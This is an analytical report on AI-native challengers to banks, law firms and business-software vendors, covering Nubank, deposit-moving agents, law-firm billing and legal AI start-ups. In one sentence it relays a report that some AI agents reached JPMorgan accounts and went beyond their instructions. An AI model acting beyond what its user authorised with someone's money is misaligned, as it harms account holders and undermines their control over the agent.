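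Nubank has come closest to displacing incumbent banks, helped by unusual conditions in Brazil. Five banks made about 80% of the country's loans, and in 2016 unpaid credit-card balances carried interest of more than 400% a year. Customers were paying a lot for poor service, so an entrant could charge much less than the banks without cutting its prices to the bare minimum. Nubank began with a credit card that had no annual fee and could be managed from a phone.

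Nubank could finance card purchases without deposits because Brazilian shops usually wait about a month for their money, and many cardholders pay their bill in roughly the same time. The cardholder's payment therefore arrives at about the time the issuer has to pay the shop, so Nubank needed little money of its own. A 2013 law had also created a licence for payment companies with lighter requirements than a bank's. In 2020 the central bank launched Pix, a free system for instant transfers, which let customers of any app pay anyone. Nubank has put the monthly cost of serving an active customer at less than $1, against monthly revenue of about $11.

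An entrant in the United States would find few of these conditions. In Brazil, Nubank took many customers whom the banks had served badly or not at all, and it forced banks to drop some fees. But even there, Itaú, the largest private bank, stayed highly profitable and earned more than three times as much as Nubank in 2024.

Incumbents have also lost business in payments. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, admitted that the bank had lost market share to PayPal and Stripe, and told investors "we got beat badly", according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. American Banker's *5 key points from Jamie Dimon's letter to investors* reports that he also named Revolut and Block, an American payments company, as rivals that start with one product and expand quickly.

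### What large banks spend on AI, and what they save

JPMorganChase's operating chief put the bank's 2026 technology budget at about $19.8 billion, or roughly $62,000 for each of its 320,000 employees. That is 10% more than in 2025, based on figures in EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*. Bank of America spent about $13 billion on technology in 2025, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America Is Upping Its Tech Budget*. These budgets pay for everything from data centres to cash machines, and AI is only part of them.

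JPMorgan's finance chief has said that the bank doubled its number of AI uses in production within a year, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground*. That count doesn't measure the value of those uses, and the available figures on value are executives' estimates. *Milos Maricic* (Maricic, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, collects the main ones. In September 2026, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost $400 million and produced $800 million in benefits. In 2025, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank got about $2 billion in benefits for the $2 billion it spent.

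If the estimates are right, Bank of America's net gain of $400 million is a little over 1% of its annual profit, and JPMorgan's net gain is zero. Some of the spending may pay off later. But it is unclear from the estimates what the banks counted as a benefit, and an hour saved is worth money to shareholders only if the bank cuts a cost or the employee does something useful with the time.

Measured savings are much harder to find. Maricic and his team read 919 earnings calls by 60 large financial firms since January 2023 and found one specific dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned, about $9 million a year, from the data company S&P Global. Analysts asked for such a figure 29 times without getting one, and JPMorgan's finance chief told them that savings from AI were "hard to prove". Maricic sells advice on cutting AI costs, so he has a reason to stress how little banks can show, but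 anyone can check his count against the transcripts.

The banks are nevertheless very profitable. Five large banks were heading for record earnings in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher* (2026), and JPMorgan earned $15.3 billion in the third quarter, about 6% more than a year earlier. JPMorgan's estimated $2 billion of AI benefits could explain only a small part of its annual profits near $60 billion, even before subtracting the cost of the AI. But with profits this large, big banks can afford to spend on AI for years without a return, which few start-ups can.

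### Who sells AI to the banks

Model developers have so far treated banks mainly as customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) describes three groups competing for Wall Street's technology budgets: suppliers of financial data, sellers of software that does analysts' work, such as the start-ups Rogo and Hebbia, and owners of research and news, such as Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic buy data from the suppliers and compete with the software sellers. Data owners such as the London Stock Exchange Group sell to both the model developers and the start-ups, so they get paid whichever wins the banks' business.

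Rogo and Hebbia are in a difficult position because the companies whose models can do an analyst's work also sell directly to the analyst's employer. Nuance had the same problem when its customers became competitors. Banks have some power to resist high prices. JPMorgan's internal AI platform uses models from more than one developer, and in July 2026 the bank told employees to be careful about how much AI they used, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). In the latest season, executives mentioned AI costs on 53% of the financial firms' calls that Maricic read, up from 3% in late 2022. He estimates that firms could cut their AI spending by about 40%, partly by switching between suppliers.

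### Agent-first banks and lenders

By the end of 2026, no agent-first bank seems to have grown large enough to threaten even a mid-sized incumbent. The closest examples are older lenders that automated their decisions before modern agents existed.

| Lender | Licence | Customers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYbank, China | Bank | More than 50 million small businesses have borrowed | Assets of about $64 billion, end of 2023 |
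| WeBank, China | Bank | 399 million people | Assets of about $75 billion, end of 2023 |
| Upstart, United States | Mostly lends through partner banks and credit unions | Borrowers who apply online | Arranged $5.9 billion of loans in 2024 |

MYbank, which opened in 2015, advertises loans that take three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involved. Its success owes a lot to its largest shareholder, Ant, whose Alipay app already handled payments for millions of shops and recorded their sales. WeBank reached customers through the messaging apps of its largest shareholder, Tencent. Both banks were new, but they started with the data and distribution of large technology companies.

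Upstart had neither advantage. Its software estimates the risk of loans and approves them, more than 90% without human involvement. The company earned $135 million in 2021, when interest rates were low. Then rates rose, investors bought fewer of its loans, and the company lost about $350 million over the next two years. Better predictions of who will repay did not protect it from the problem that LendingClub had faced in 2016.

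Newer companies are much smaller. Catena Labs, whose founders include a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Circle, announced in May 2025 that it had raised $18 million to build a regulated "AI-native" financial institution. JPMorgan budgets that much for technology every eight hours. A small team with agents might still build good banking software cheaply, but agents don't reduce the capital that regulators require or make depositors trust an unfamiliar company. Established fintech companies can also adopt agents. Klarna, which uses them for customer service, already has a Swedish banking licence.

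### Could agents move customers' idle money?

An entrant might hurt banks badly without becoming a bank itself. In 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that agents could move households' cash from accounts that pay about 0.1% to ones that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would gain at least $320 a year. Apollo could benefit if savers took money out of banks, but that does not make the argument wrong. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, likewise thinks banks can no longer count on their customers' inertia.

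The agent would need to read the customer's accounts, estimate how much she needs for bills, find a better rate, open an account, move the spare money, and return it in time if a large bill arrives. Meta's Muse can read the accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, and offer advice based on what it finds. It does not yet transfer deposits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits*. Even so, International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that shares of JPMorgan and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days as Muse became America's most popular free app.

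According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), customers of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn no interest. The three banks together earned about $109 billion after tax in 2025. If some of these deposits left and the banks replaced them with funding that costs 4%, their after-tax profit would fall roughly as follows, assuming a 21% tax rate.

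| Share of the $1.6 trillion that leaves | Extra cost a year | After tax | Share of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.4 billion | $5.1 billion | 5% |
| 25% | $16 billion | $12.6 billion | 12% |
| 50% | $32 billion | $25.3 billion | 23% |

Banks might lose more by raising rates to stop the money from leaving. According to a Reuters calculation reported by The Jerusalem Post, banks would pay about $79 billion more a year if competition pushed the average rate on the $3.8 trillion in American savings accounts from about 1.9% to 4%. The cost is so high because every saver would get the higher rate, including those who never use an agent. A bank would therefore prefer to offer better rates only to customers who threaten to leave, but this works less well as more customers have agents that can make the threat for them.

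China provides a precedent. In 2012, Chinese money-market funds paid 3.6 percentage points more than current accounts but had fewer than 3 million investors, according to Zheng's article *个人Agent，或将掀起新的存款保卫战* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In 2013, Alipay let users put spare cash into one such fund, Yu'e Bao, through its payment app. By the end of that year, the fund had 43 million customers and 185 billion yuan. People moved their money when it became easy, although the better rate had already been available. The fund kept 92% of its assets in bank deposits and similar balances, so banks got most of the money back but had to pay much more for it.

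Chinese savers now have less to gain from moving their deposits. Zheng calculates that moving 10,000 yuan from a current account to Yu'e Bao earned about 357 yuan a year in 2013 and would earn 85 to 92 yuan in October 2026. American savers have nearly as much to gain as Chinese savers did in 2013, so the Yu'e Bao precedent may be more relevant to them.

Moynihan replies that people keep money in current accounts to pay bills, and that Bank of America's customers already hold their investment cash in products that pay interest. An agent that earns someone $5 but causes a missed payment has not helped. He is probably right about much of the $1.6 trillion, which also includes businesses' cash for wages and suppliers. But customers keep some of it as a margin for error, and a good forecast of next month's bills would let them keep less.

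For now, banks are also preventing agents from moving the money. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks outside agents that log in with a customer's password, though it lets customers share data through approved services. Citi forbids outside agents from logging in or making transactions but allows some read-only access. In China, the owners of 151 apps, including several banks, refused to let ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant operate the apps. An agent can tell a customer that she is losing $320 a year, but because of these restrictions she has to make the transfer herself.

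Banks have a security reason to restrict AI agents. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, describes fraud and identity checks that banks did not design for software acting as the customer. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents had reached JPMorgan accounts and gone beyond their instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify this. The restrictions also protect the banks' cheapest funding, so banks have a financial interest in warning about agents. Their motives will be easier to judge by whether they keep the restrictions if agents can identify themselves reliably. Meta and Sierra are developing a standard for such identification. Scalable Capital, a German bank, already lets customers place trades through ChatGPT and Claude. The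 customer must approve each trade, and the assistant cannot withdraw money.

Liability is a harder problem. American law generally makes a bank refund transfers that a customer did not authorise. But if the customer gave someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers usually count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The law was not written for an agent that has permission to pay bills and then empties the account by mistake. The customer, the bank and the agent's developer could each argue that another should pay. Until courts or regulators settle this, cautious customers have a good reason to limit an agent to advice.

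These obstacles will probably delay large movements of deposits rather than prevent them. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Slok may be premature, but not by much. Inertia is the weaker reason, because an agent notices and compares offers for the depositor, which British customers still had to do themselves after the switching scheme handled their paperwork. Rules about who may compete for the money could matter more. In October 2026 a federal regulator left open whether companies may pay rewards on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, and a trade group for small banks sued to stop cryptocurrency firms from getting national charters.

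Some banks plan to offer the service before an outsider does. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026) describes a regional bank that expects the industry to rely on its customer relationships and provide the same cash-management tools as the outsiders. JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, which would automatically move clients' money between current accounts and better-paying investments at its own brokerage. JPMorgan would keep the customer but earn less from the money. If a customer moved $10,000 from a current account to a JPMorgan fund with a 0.4% fee, the bank's yearly income from that money would fall from $390 to $40.

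## Law firms against legal start-ups

Large law firms earn much of their profit from the time of associates, the junior lawyers who do much of the research, first drafting and document review. AI can already do a good part of this work, so clients may soon be able to get it more cheaply. Yet American law firms' profits grew by an average of 13% in 2025, while the start-ups that compete directly with them remain tiny.

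### How partners profit from associates' hours

Most commercial law firms charge for each hour a lawyer works on a client's case or deal. The equity partners own the firm and divide its profit. They find clients and supervise, while associates and non-equity partners, senior lawyers who have the title but no ownership, work most of the hours. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) uses the Law Firm Financial Index (LFFI), which the information company Thomson Reuters produces quarterly. In the second quarter of 2026, associates at the average American firm worked 1.47 hours for every hour an equity partner worked, and non-equity partners worked 0.91. The firm charges more for these hours than they cost, and the equity partners keep the difference.

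Suppose a case takes 100 hours of associates' time and ten hours of a partner's. The firm bills the associates at $600 an hour and the partner at $1,000, and the associates cost it $300 an hour in pay and overheads. The client pays $70,000, of which the partners keep $40,000. AI then cuts the associates' time to 40 hours and adds $2,000 in software costs.

| Situation | Client pays | Partners keep |
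|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Hourly billing, associates idle for the other 60 hours | $34,000 | $2,000 |
| Hourly billing, firm employs fewer associates | $34,000 | $20,000 |
| Hourly billing, another client buys the 60 hours | $34,000 | $38,000 |
| Fixed fee of $70,000, fewer associates | $70,000 | $56,000 |
| Fixed fee of $50,000, fewer associates | $50,000 | $36,000 |

The same software can nearly wipe out the partners' profit or raise it by 40%, depending on how the firm bills and how much work it has. Even under hourly billing, a busy firm loses little, because it can sell the hours it saves to other clients. A firm short of work bills fewer hours but still pays its associates' salaries. Under a fixed fee, the partners keep the saving until a rival quotes less.

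Firms can also lose some hours to AI without losing revenue. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), they collect only 85.6% of the value of associates' time, partly because they write off inefficient hours. AI can remove those hours first.

According to the same report, about 90% of clients' legal spending is still billed by the hour. Clients say they want firms to propose a better way to charge, while firms complain that clients convert every fixed price back into an hourly rate. A firm with plenty of hourly work has little reason to change its pricing first, which is consistent with Arrow's argument about incumbents replacing their own profits.

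In a survey of Britain's 100 largest law firms by the accountancy firm PwC, the firms estimated that AI could eventually save about 18% of their chargeable hours (Rose 2026, *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*). A firm that lost that many hours and found no other work would have to raise its rates by 22% to keep its revenue. American firms have recently raised rates by about 7% a year, so three years of such increases would be enough, before allowing for inflation.

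### Who may own a law firm

Almost every American state bars nonlawyers from owning part of a law firm or sharing in its fees. The states follow Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which is meant to stop investors from pressing lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. A start-up therefore can't sell shares in a law firm to venture capitalists or give its engineers stock in one. Partners in established firms usually take the profit out each year and, under the same rule, can't sell their stakes to outside investors when they retire, so they have little reason to pay for technology that takes ten years to earn back its cost.

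Start-ups often get around the rule by setting up two companies. Lawyers own one, a law firm that advises clients. Investors own the other, a technology company that provides the law firm with software, marketing and office staff. The law firm pays for these services, but it can't hand over a percentage of its legal fees. Goodman writes in the *Law Gazette* that Norm Law, a New York firm, is a separate entity from Norm Ai, the software company that launched it.

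Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms from January 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners. Their reach beyond Arizona is limited because their lawyers still need admission in each state where they practise. A 2025 California law also restricts how the state's lawyers share fees with such firms.

England and Wales went further and earlier. A 2007 law allowed non-lawyers to own law firms, and regulators issued the first licences in 2011. English law also reserves only a few tasks for authorised lawyers, such as conducting a court case, so almost anyone may give general legal advice.

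Reputation and relationships with clients seem to protect large commercial firms more than ownership rules do. If the rules were their main protection, English firms should have lost much more ground than American ones by now. But Rose reports that Britain's ten largest firms now earn 51% of the top 100's fee income, up from 45% two years ago, mostly at the expense of other firms in the top 50. Outside ownership may have mattered more in consumer work, such as injury claims and house purchases.

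### LegalZoom, Axiom, Clearspire and Atrium

Four American start-ups tried to change legal services before language models could draft a contract. Two of them grew large and two closed.

LegalZoom, which launched in 2001, sells documents such as wills and company registrations to consumers and small businesses. Customers answer questions online and software fills in the form. Because LegalZoom was not a law firm, it could take outside investment but could not give legal advice. It spent years fighting claims in several states that it was practising law without a licence. Its revenue rose from $156 million in 2011 to $682 million in 2024, or about 12% a year, and its profit in 2024 was $30 million. Many of its customers would otherwise have used no lawyer, which fits the first half of Christensen's theory. But in more than 20 years it has not moved up to the work of large law firms.

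Axiom, founded in 2000, lends experienced lawyers to companies' legal departments for months at a time. It charges less than a large firm because it has no partners to pay and needs little office space. The client's legal department supervises the work, so Axiom did not need to be a law firm. The private equity firm Permira bought a controlling stake in 2019, after Axiom had started the process of going public.

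Clearspire opened in Washington in 2010 and did compete as a law firm, using the two-company structure. Its lawyers worked from home on a custom software platform and charged fixed fees. The platform cost millions of dollars, and Clearspire apparently never won enough work from large companies to pay for it. Clearspire closed in 2014.

Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, started Atrium in 2017 and raised about $75 million to provide legal services to other start-ups at predictable prices. It operated through two companies, and its engineers built tools for its lawyers. In January 2020 Atrium laid off most of its lawyers to concentrate on software, and two months later it shut down. Kan conceded that Atrium had not become much more efficient than an ordinary law firm.

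Atrium's costs help explain the difference. It had to pay lawyers to do the work and engineers to build tools that saved only some of the lawyers' time, while charging clients less than its rivals did. LegalZoom sold a product that needed hardly any lawyers, and Axiom spent little on technology. Four companies are too few to prove a pattern, but they show that today's entrants need agents that save more of their lawyers' time than Atrium's tools did, enough to pay for the engineers and still allow a lower price.

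### Selling AI to law firms

Harvey, founded in 2022, sells AI for research, drafting and document review. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that by September 2026 the company had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions). Its more than 3,000 customers included 80% of the top 100 law firms and 20% of the Fortune 500. The average customer therefore pays roughly $130,000 a year.

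For a large law firm this is a small expense, less than the salary of one new associate. But four in five of the top firms use the same product, so it gives none of them much of a lead. In Teece's terms, it is an asset that anyone can buy. Any lasting advantage has to come from a firm's clients, reputation and past work, or from how well it reorganises around the tool.

Harvey also sells to law firms' clients. A company's legal department that uses Harvey to review its own contracts has less reason to send them to a law firm, so the product that speeds up a firm's work can also reduce how much work its clients send.

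Investors have valued Harvey at about 39 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing quickly and eventually earn good margins. Its most obvious problem, which Nuance also had and Rogo and Hebbia have in banking, is that model developers can sell directly to its customers. Anthropic, whose legal tools helped set off the 2026 fall in software shares, sells Claude for Legal. *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (Dina, 2026) describes Harvey and Anthropic as rivals in AI that drafts documents, does research and reviews contracts. Anthropic has a cost advantage because it does not have to pay another company for its model, while Harvey has specialised products and relationships with most of the large firms.

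Harvey has started to reduce its dependence on the model developers. It recently introduced Tenet, its first in-house model, which it built by further training an open-weight model. It plans to spend much of its latest $550 million on computing. If Tenet works well enough, Harvey can use it for routine tasks and negotiate better prices for the rest. No comparable revenue figure for Claude for Legal appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how much business Harvey is losing to it.

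The market is also crowded. Goodman cites a count of 855 legal products that use generative AI, more than twice as many as in February 2025. Competition among so many suppliers should hold prices down, and law firms and their clients would then keep most of the saving.

In January 2026 there was speculation that Harvey would open its own law firm. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, denied it and said Harvey had a larger market in helping every firm and legal department use AI. A law firm owned by Harvey would also compete with Harvey's customers.

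### Competing with law firms

The table covers five agent-first law firms.

| Firm | Work | Pricing | Lawyers | Clients | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosby, New York | Commercial contracts | Per document | – | Fast-growing technology companies | – |
| Norm Law, New York | Legal and compliance work | By outcome | 40 | Large financial institutions | – |
| Eudia Counsel, Arizona | Contracts, support for litigation | – | – | Eudia's clients include Duracell and Cargill | – |
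| General Legal, United States | Contracts, employment law | Flat fees | 14 full-time | – | About $2 million, annualised |
| Garfield, England | Unpaid invoices | From £2 a letter at launch | A founder checks the documents | Businesses owed money, other law firms | – |

The dashes mark details that do not appear to be public. For *A fancy deck and a round of funding doesn't make a law firm*, Huber asked several of these companies about their plans. Crosby did not reply. Norm Law, which says it is building a full-service firm, declined to explain how it would expand from its niche.

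General Legal is the only one of these start-ups with a published revenue figure. beSpacific's *AI-Native Firms Are Luring Frustrated Lawyers Away From Big Law*, an extract from a Bloomberg Law story, reports that the firm has raised $11.5 million. Its annualised revenue works out at about $143,000 per full-time lawyer, less than the $225,000 that large American firms pay a first-year associate. General Legal's lawyers also receive shares in the company. Its agents have not yet produced unusually high revenue per lawyer, though a new firm normally hires before it has enough work. Co-founder JP Mohler predicts that General Legal will be the world's largest law firm in ten years. To match Kirkland & Ellis's 2024 revenue of about $8.8 billion, it would have to more than double its revenue every year for a decade.

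Norm Law has the most money behind it. Dina reports that Norm Ai has raised over $260 million and was valued at $1.2 billion in its July 2026 funding round. That valuation includes a software business with many financial institutions as customers, so it is a poor measure of the law firm's worth. But the software business gives Norm Law existing ties to potential clients, which Clearspire lacked. Norm Ai asked its software customers what they wanted from an outside law firm before it launched one, and the investment firm Blackstone both invests in Norm Ai and uses its software.

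Eudia, a California company, acquired several providers of outsourced legal services and opened its Arizona law firm in September 2025. Its chief executive told Huber that some tasks take a tenth to a fifth of the usual time and money. He did not say what share of a client's legal bill those tasks make up. If they make up a tenth of the bill and AI cuts their price by 90%, the client saves 9% of the bill.

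Garfield handles debts that are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Its software reads the invoice and contract, checks whether the claim is valid, writes to the debtor and prepares the documents for court. At its launch in 2025, prices started at £2 for a reminder letter and £50 for a claim form. England's solicitors' regulator approved it on conditions that included a ban on the system proposing case law, an area where language models often make mistakes.

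According to Goodman, Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, checks every document before it goes out, which limits how much the firm can grow. If he takes ten minutes to check a claim for which Garfield charges £50, he can check about 48 a day, and the firm earns at most £300 for each hour of his time, or about £530,000 a year. By Rose's figures, British firms ranked 51 to 100 already charge an average of £264 an hour. Garfield therefore needs to make the checks much faster or have software do some of them. Young expects an automated checker to pass most documents eventually and send him only the doubtful ones.

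Of these firms, Garfield comes closest to Christensen's idea of disruption, since many of its customers would otherwise have written off the debt. Young wants to extend the system to other kinds of civil claims, which follow much the same procedure. Norm Law is doing the opposite by starting with demanding clients, whom the best incumbents will fight to keep.

The entrants have been more successful at hiring. Mike Schmidtberger, who had led the executive committee of the large firm Sidley Austin, joined Norm Law in January 2026, and nearly all of General Legal's lawyers came from big firms. These hires could matter a great deal, because lawyers generally can't sign agreements not to compete with a former firm, and a partner's clients may follow. But Thomson Reuters finds that fewer than a third of partners who change firms bring all their clients and their team. Mid-level associates, whom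 General Legal recruits, usually have few clients to bring.

Small firms can also use AI without claiming to be a new kind of firm. Lex Generalis, which venture capitalists founded in Arizona to serve start-ups, drafts documents with Claude and other tools and charges about $400 to $700 an hour. That is well below the $1,000 average at the 100 largest American firms, but other American firms average around $600. Clients can already get a lower price from an ordinary midsize firm, so the entrants have to beat that price too.

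New firms keep appearing. Nichols (2026) reports that Blackletter raised $6 million in November 2026 to build a law firm on its own AI. Lawhive, a British legal technology company, got a law firm more quickly by buying an existing one, Woodstock Legal Services. But investors have put far more money into companies that sell tools. Harvey alone has raised over $1.5 billion, several times as much as Norm Ai, General Legal and Blackletter combined.

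Kent Zimmermann, who advises law firms on strategy and mergers, told Huber that agent-first firms will most likely end up doing routine, document-heavy work, and that some incumbents may buy them. His clients are incumbents, but his forecast seems reasonable for the next few years. Routine contracts are easy to price and check. In a takeover or a major lawsuit, a mistake could cost far more than the legal fee, so the client has less reason to try an unfamiliar firm to save money.

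### Profits at established firms

Thomson Reuters collects financial data from 184 American law firms. It sells research and AI software to lawyers, which gives it a reason to encourage spending on technology, but the figures come from the firms' own results. The table shows growth from a year earlier. The first-quarter figures are from Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from Miranda and from Arvizu (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*.

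| Growth from a year earlier | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rates agreed with clients | 7.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Hours worked | 1.9% | 2.7% | – |
| Lawyers' pay and related costs | 8.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Overheads | – | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Profit | 13.0% | – | 12.9% |

The index, which combines rates, hours, productivity and costs, fell from 63 in the third quarter of 2025 to its long-run average of 55 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose sharply. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that 2026 was on course to be the strongest year for legal work since 2021.

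Separate figures from the bank Wells Fargo give a similar result for more than 140 firms, including 69 of the 100 with the highest revenue. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that these firms' revenue rose by 12.4% and their hours by 4.8%, which implies that revenue per hour grew by about 7%. The 100 largest American firms earned about $158 billion in 2024, so growth of 12% would add about $19 billion, or thousands of times General Legal's annualised revenue.

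Higher rates account for most of the growth in profit. Suppose a firm began 2025 with revenue of $100 million and profit of $40 million, and its costs rose by 8%. With 1.9% more hours and 7.3% higher rates, its profit would have grown by about 11%. If rates had risen by only 3%, roughly in line with inflation, its profit would have grown by less than 1%. Firms have let their costs grow at a pace they can afford only while clients accept large annual rate increases.

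AI has helped these firms, though so far perhaps more by creating legal work than by helping lawyers do it. According to LawFuel, a meaningful part of the new work comes from the AI investment boom, including work on building and financing data centres. There is much less evidence that using AI saves the firms money. Rose reports that two-thirds of Britain's top 100 firms have introduced it, but only 8% say they have made money from it. PwC warns that firms may be adding new technology to old ways of working, as one would expect from Henderson and Clark's argument.

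American firms have not yet used AI to reduce their staff, and they employed 2.9% more lawyers in 2025. Arvizu finds that spending on technology and on organising firms' knowledge rose by 11.6% in the second quarter of 2026, so AI is still adding to costs. Some of the gain from the boom has therefore gone to lawyers as pay and to software suppliers as revenue.

### Are higher rates hiding lost work?

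Rising hourly rates can make a shrinking law firm look healthy. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours of routine work at $600 an hour and 100 hours of difficult work at $1,000 an hour. If clients take half of the routine work elsewhere, the firm's average rate rises 8%, from $800 to $867, while its revenue falls from $160,000 to $130,000.

This can't explain the recent results, because total hours have grown too. Associates' hours have also risen relative to partners', when they should have fallen if clients were taking away routine work, which goes mostly to junior lawyers. In the second quarter of 2026, associates worked 4.3% more hours than a year earlier and equity partners worked 1.2% fewer. At the end of 2025, the ratio of associates' hours to equity partners' hours was the highest on record. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* describes continued hiring across the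 legal industry in the autumn.

Work moved to cheaper providers in 2025, but mainly to other established firms. In the second half of the year, hours grew by nearly 5% at midsize firms and by less than 2% at the 100 largest. The Thomson Reuters Institute attributed part of the shift to large companies looking for lower rates. Clients as a group paid less per hour for the average legal service than in 2024, even though the average firm had raised its rates by 7.3%. Moving work to cheaper firms can offset such increases. For example, if a firm charging $1,000 an hour and one charging $600 both raise their rates by 7%, a client of the first can cancel out the increase by moving about one-sixth of its hours to the second.

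The shift seems to have stalled in 2026. Midsize firms slowed their rate increases to 5.3% in the first quarter, compared with 9.8% at the top 100, yet their hours grew more slowly than those of the 200 largest firms. Their costs also rose faster than the value of their work. In the second quarter, hours per lawyer improved at the larger firms and fell at the midsize ones. In the United States and Britain, the largest firms have pulled ahead on profit, and midsize firms are under the most pressure, as BCG predicted.

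Work that moves to clients' own staff is harder to detect. If a company's legal work grows by 10% and its own lawyers take half of the increase, its law firms still see their hours rise and may never learn what they missed. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, 52% of corporate legal staff expected a larger share of work to move in-house within five years. Among Britain's large firms, 68% told PwC they feared that clients would automate work or press for lower rates, while only 30% were concerned about disruptive competitors. The revenue figures so far suggest the firms are right to worry more about clients, though PwC thinks they may be underestimating new competitors.

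Clients have not pushed law firms very hard yet. More than 80% of senior in-house lawyers do not require their outside firms to use AI, and many don't know whether the firms use it. Firms in Wells Fargo's sample took 5% longer to collect their money in the first half of 2026, and the amount of work they had not yet been paid for rose by 17.7%. The slower payment may be an early sign of resistance from clients, but it could also just be a side effect of the firms doing more work.

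Through the middle of 2026, the established firms were winning, the largest by the most. Predictions of a reversal have been premature. At the start of 2026, Thomson Reuters forecast that firms' hours would be shrinking by the middle of the year, but hours kept growing.

But these results come from a boom, when firms can resell any hours AI saves, and a recession would be a harder test. After the 2008 financial crisis, law firms laid off thousands of lawyers, and companies hired many of them into their own legal departments. These lawyers knew how firms billed and which work a cheaper lawyer could do. Firms that had been raising rates by 5% to 6% a year settled for 2%, and annual increases stayed small for most of the next decade. In another downturn, companies could again hire laid-off lawyers, this time giving them Harvey or Claude, while firms would be paying associates who had too little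 work.

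## Business software: vendors, start-ups and model developers

Established vendors of business software now have two new kinds of competitor. Start-ups build agents for a particular job, as Harvey does for lawyers, and model developers sell general agents that can work across most of a customer's programs. By one estimate, start-ups already earn more than established vendors from AI applications. But in coding, the largest market for agents built for one job, the most successful start-up spent more running its product than customers paid for it, and SpaceX bought it in 2026.

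### Three ways to do the same job

Suppose a sales manager wants to know which customers are likely to cancel, and what to offer them. Salesforce's customer database, a typical system of record, holds past sales and contract dates. Complaints are in a support program, the signed contracts are in Docusign, and much of the rest is in email. Salesforce can offer the manager its own agent, Agentforce. A start-up can sell an agent that does only this job and draws on all four sources. Or the manager can connect a general agent, such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex, to the same programs.

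Established vendors are vulnerable because most charge per seat, a fee for each employee who uses the program. A customer with 100 seats at $150 a month pays $180,000 a year. If agents let 70 people do the same work, the vendor loses $54,000 of that. If it charged $2 for each task its own agent completed, it would need 27,000 tasks a year to make up the loss, and the customer might give those tasks to another company's agent.

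The vendor has an advantage because it decides how outsiders reach the data. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging program, so that outside software could no longer copy and store messages in bulk. This hurt start-ups such as Glean, which searches all of a company's programs at once.

By September 2026 Salesforce and Anthropic had announced Claudeforce, which lets employees work with Salesforce's data from inside Claude. a16z calls Claude the "front door", while Salesforce still controls the data and what anyone can do with it. Salesforce gives up some contact with users and, in return, makes them less likely to move their data elsewhere.

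That could be a bad deal for a vendor with less bargaining power. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes three ways the owner of a general agent can weaken the software it uses. The owner can build a substitute, or set the agent to use a rival's tool first. The owner can also learn from what passes through the agent, such as which tools people use and where those tools fail, even if its contracts forbid training on customers' data. Open standards for connecting programs to agents don't prevent any of this. Salesforce at least negotiated a partnership, whereas most start-ups connect through an open standard on terms that the agent's owner can change.

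Hydari and Muzaffar think a vendor can often safely give up its screens but should keep the parts that make someone accountable. Suppose a company's finance department must approve any discount above 20%. In the system of record, a tested setting blocks the sale until finance approves the discount, and records who approved it. If the rule moves into an agent's written instructions, the company has to keep it up to date and, if an auditor asks, prove that the agent followed it. Hydari and Muzaffar call this future burden "rule debt". Avoiding it is a good reason to keep paying for a system of record that employees rarely open, though perhaps not at the old price per seat.

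### What start-ups earn from AI applications

The most cited evidence that start-ups are winning comes from the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that start-ups earned "nearly $2" from AI applications for every $1 that incumbents earned. It put start-ups' share of the $19 billion market at 63%, up from 36% a year earlier. Those figures imply about $12 billion for start-ups and $7 billion for incumbents, or $1.70 for every $1.

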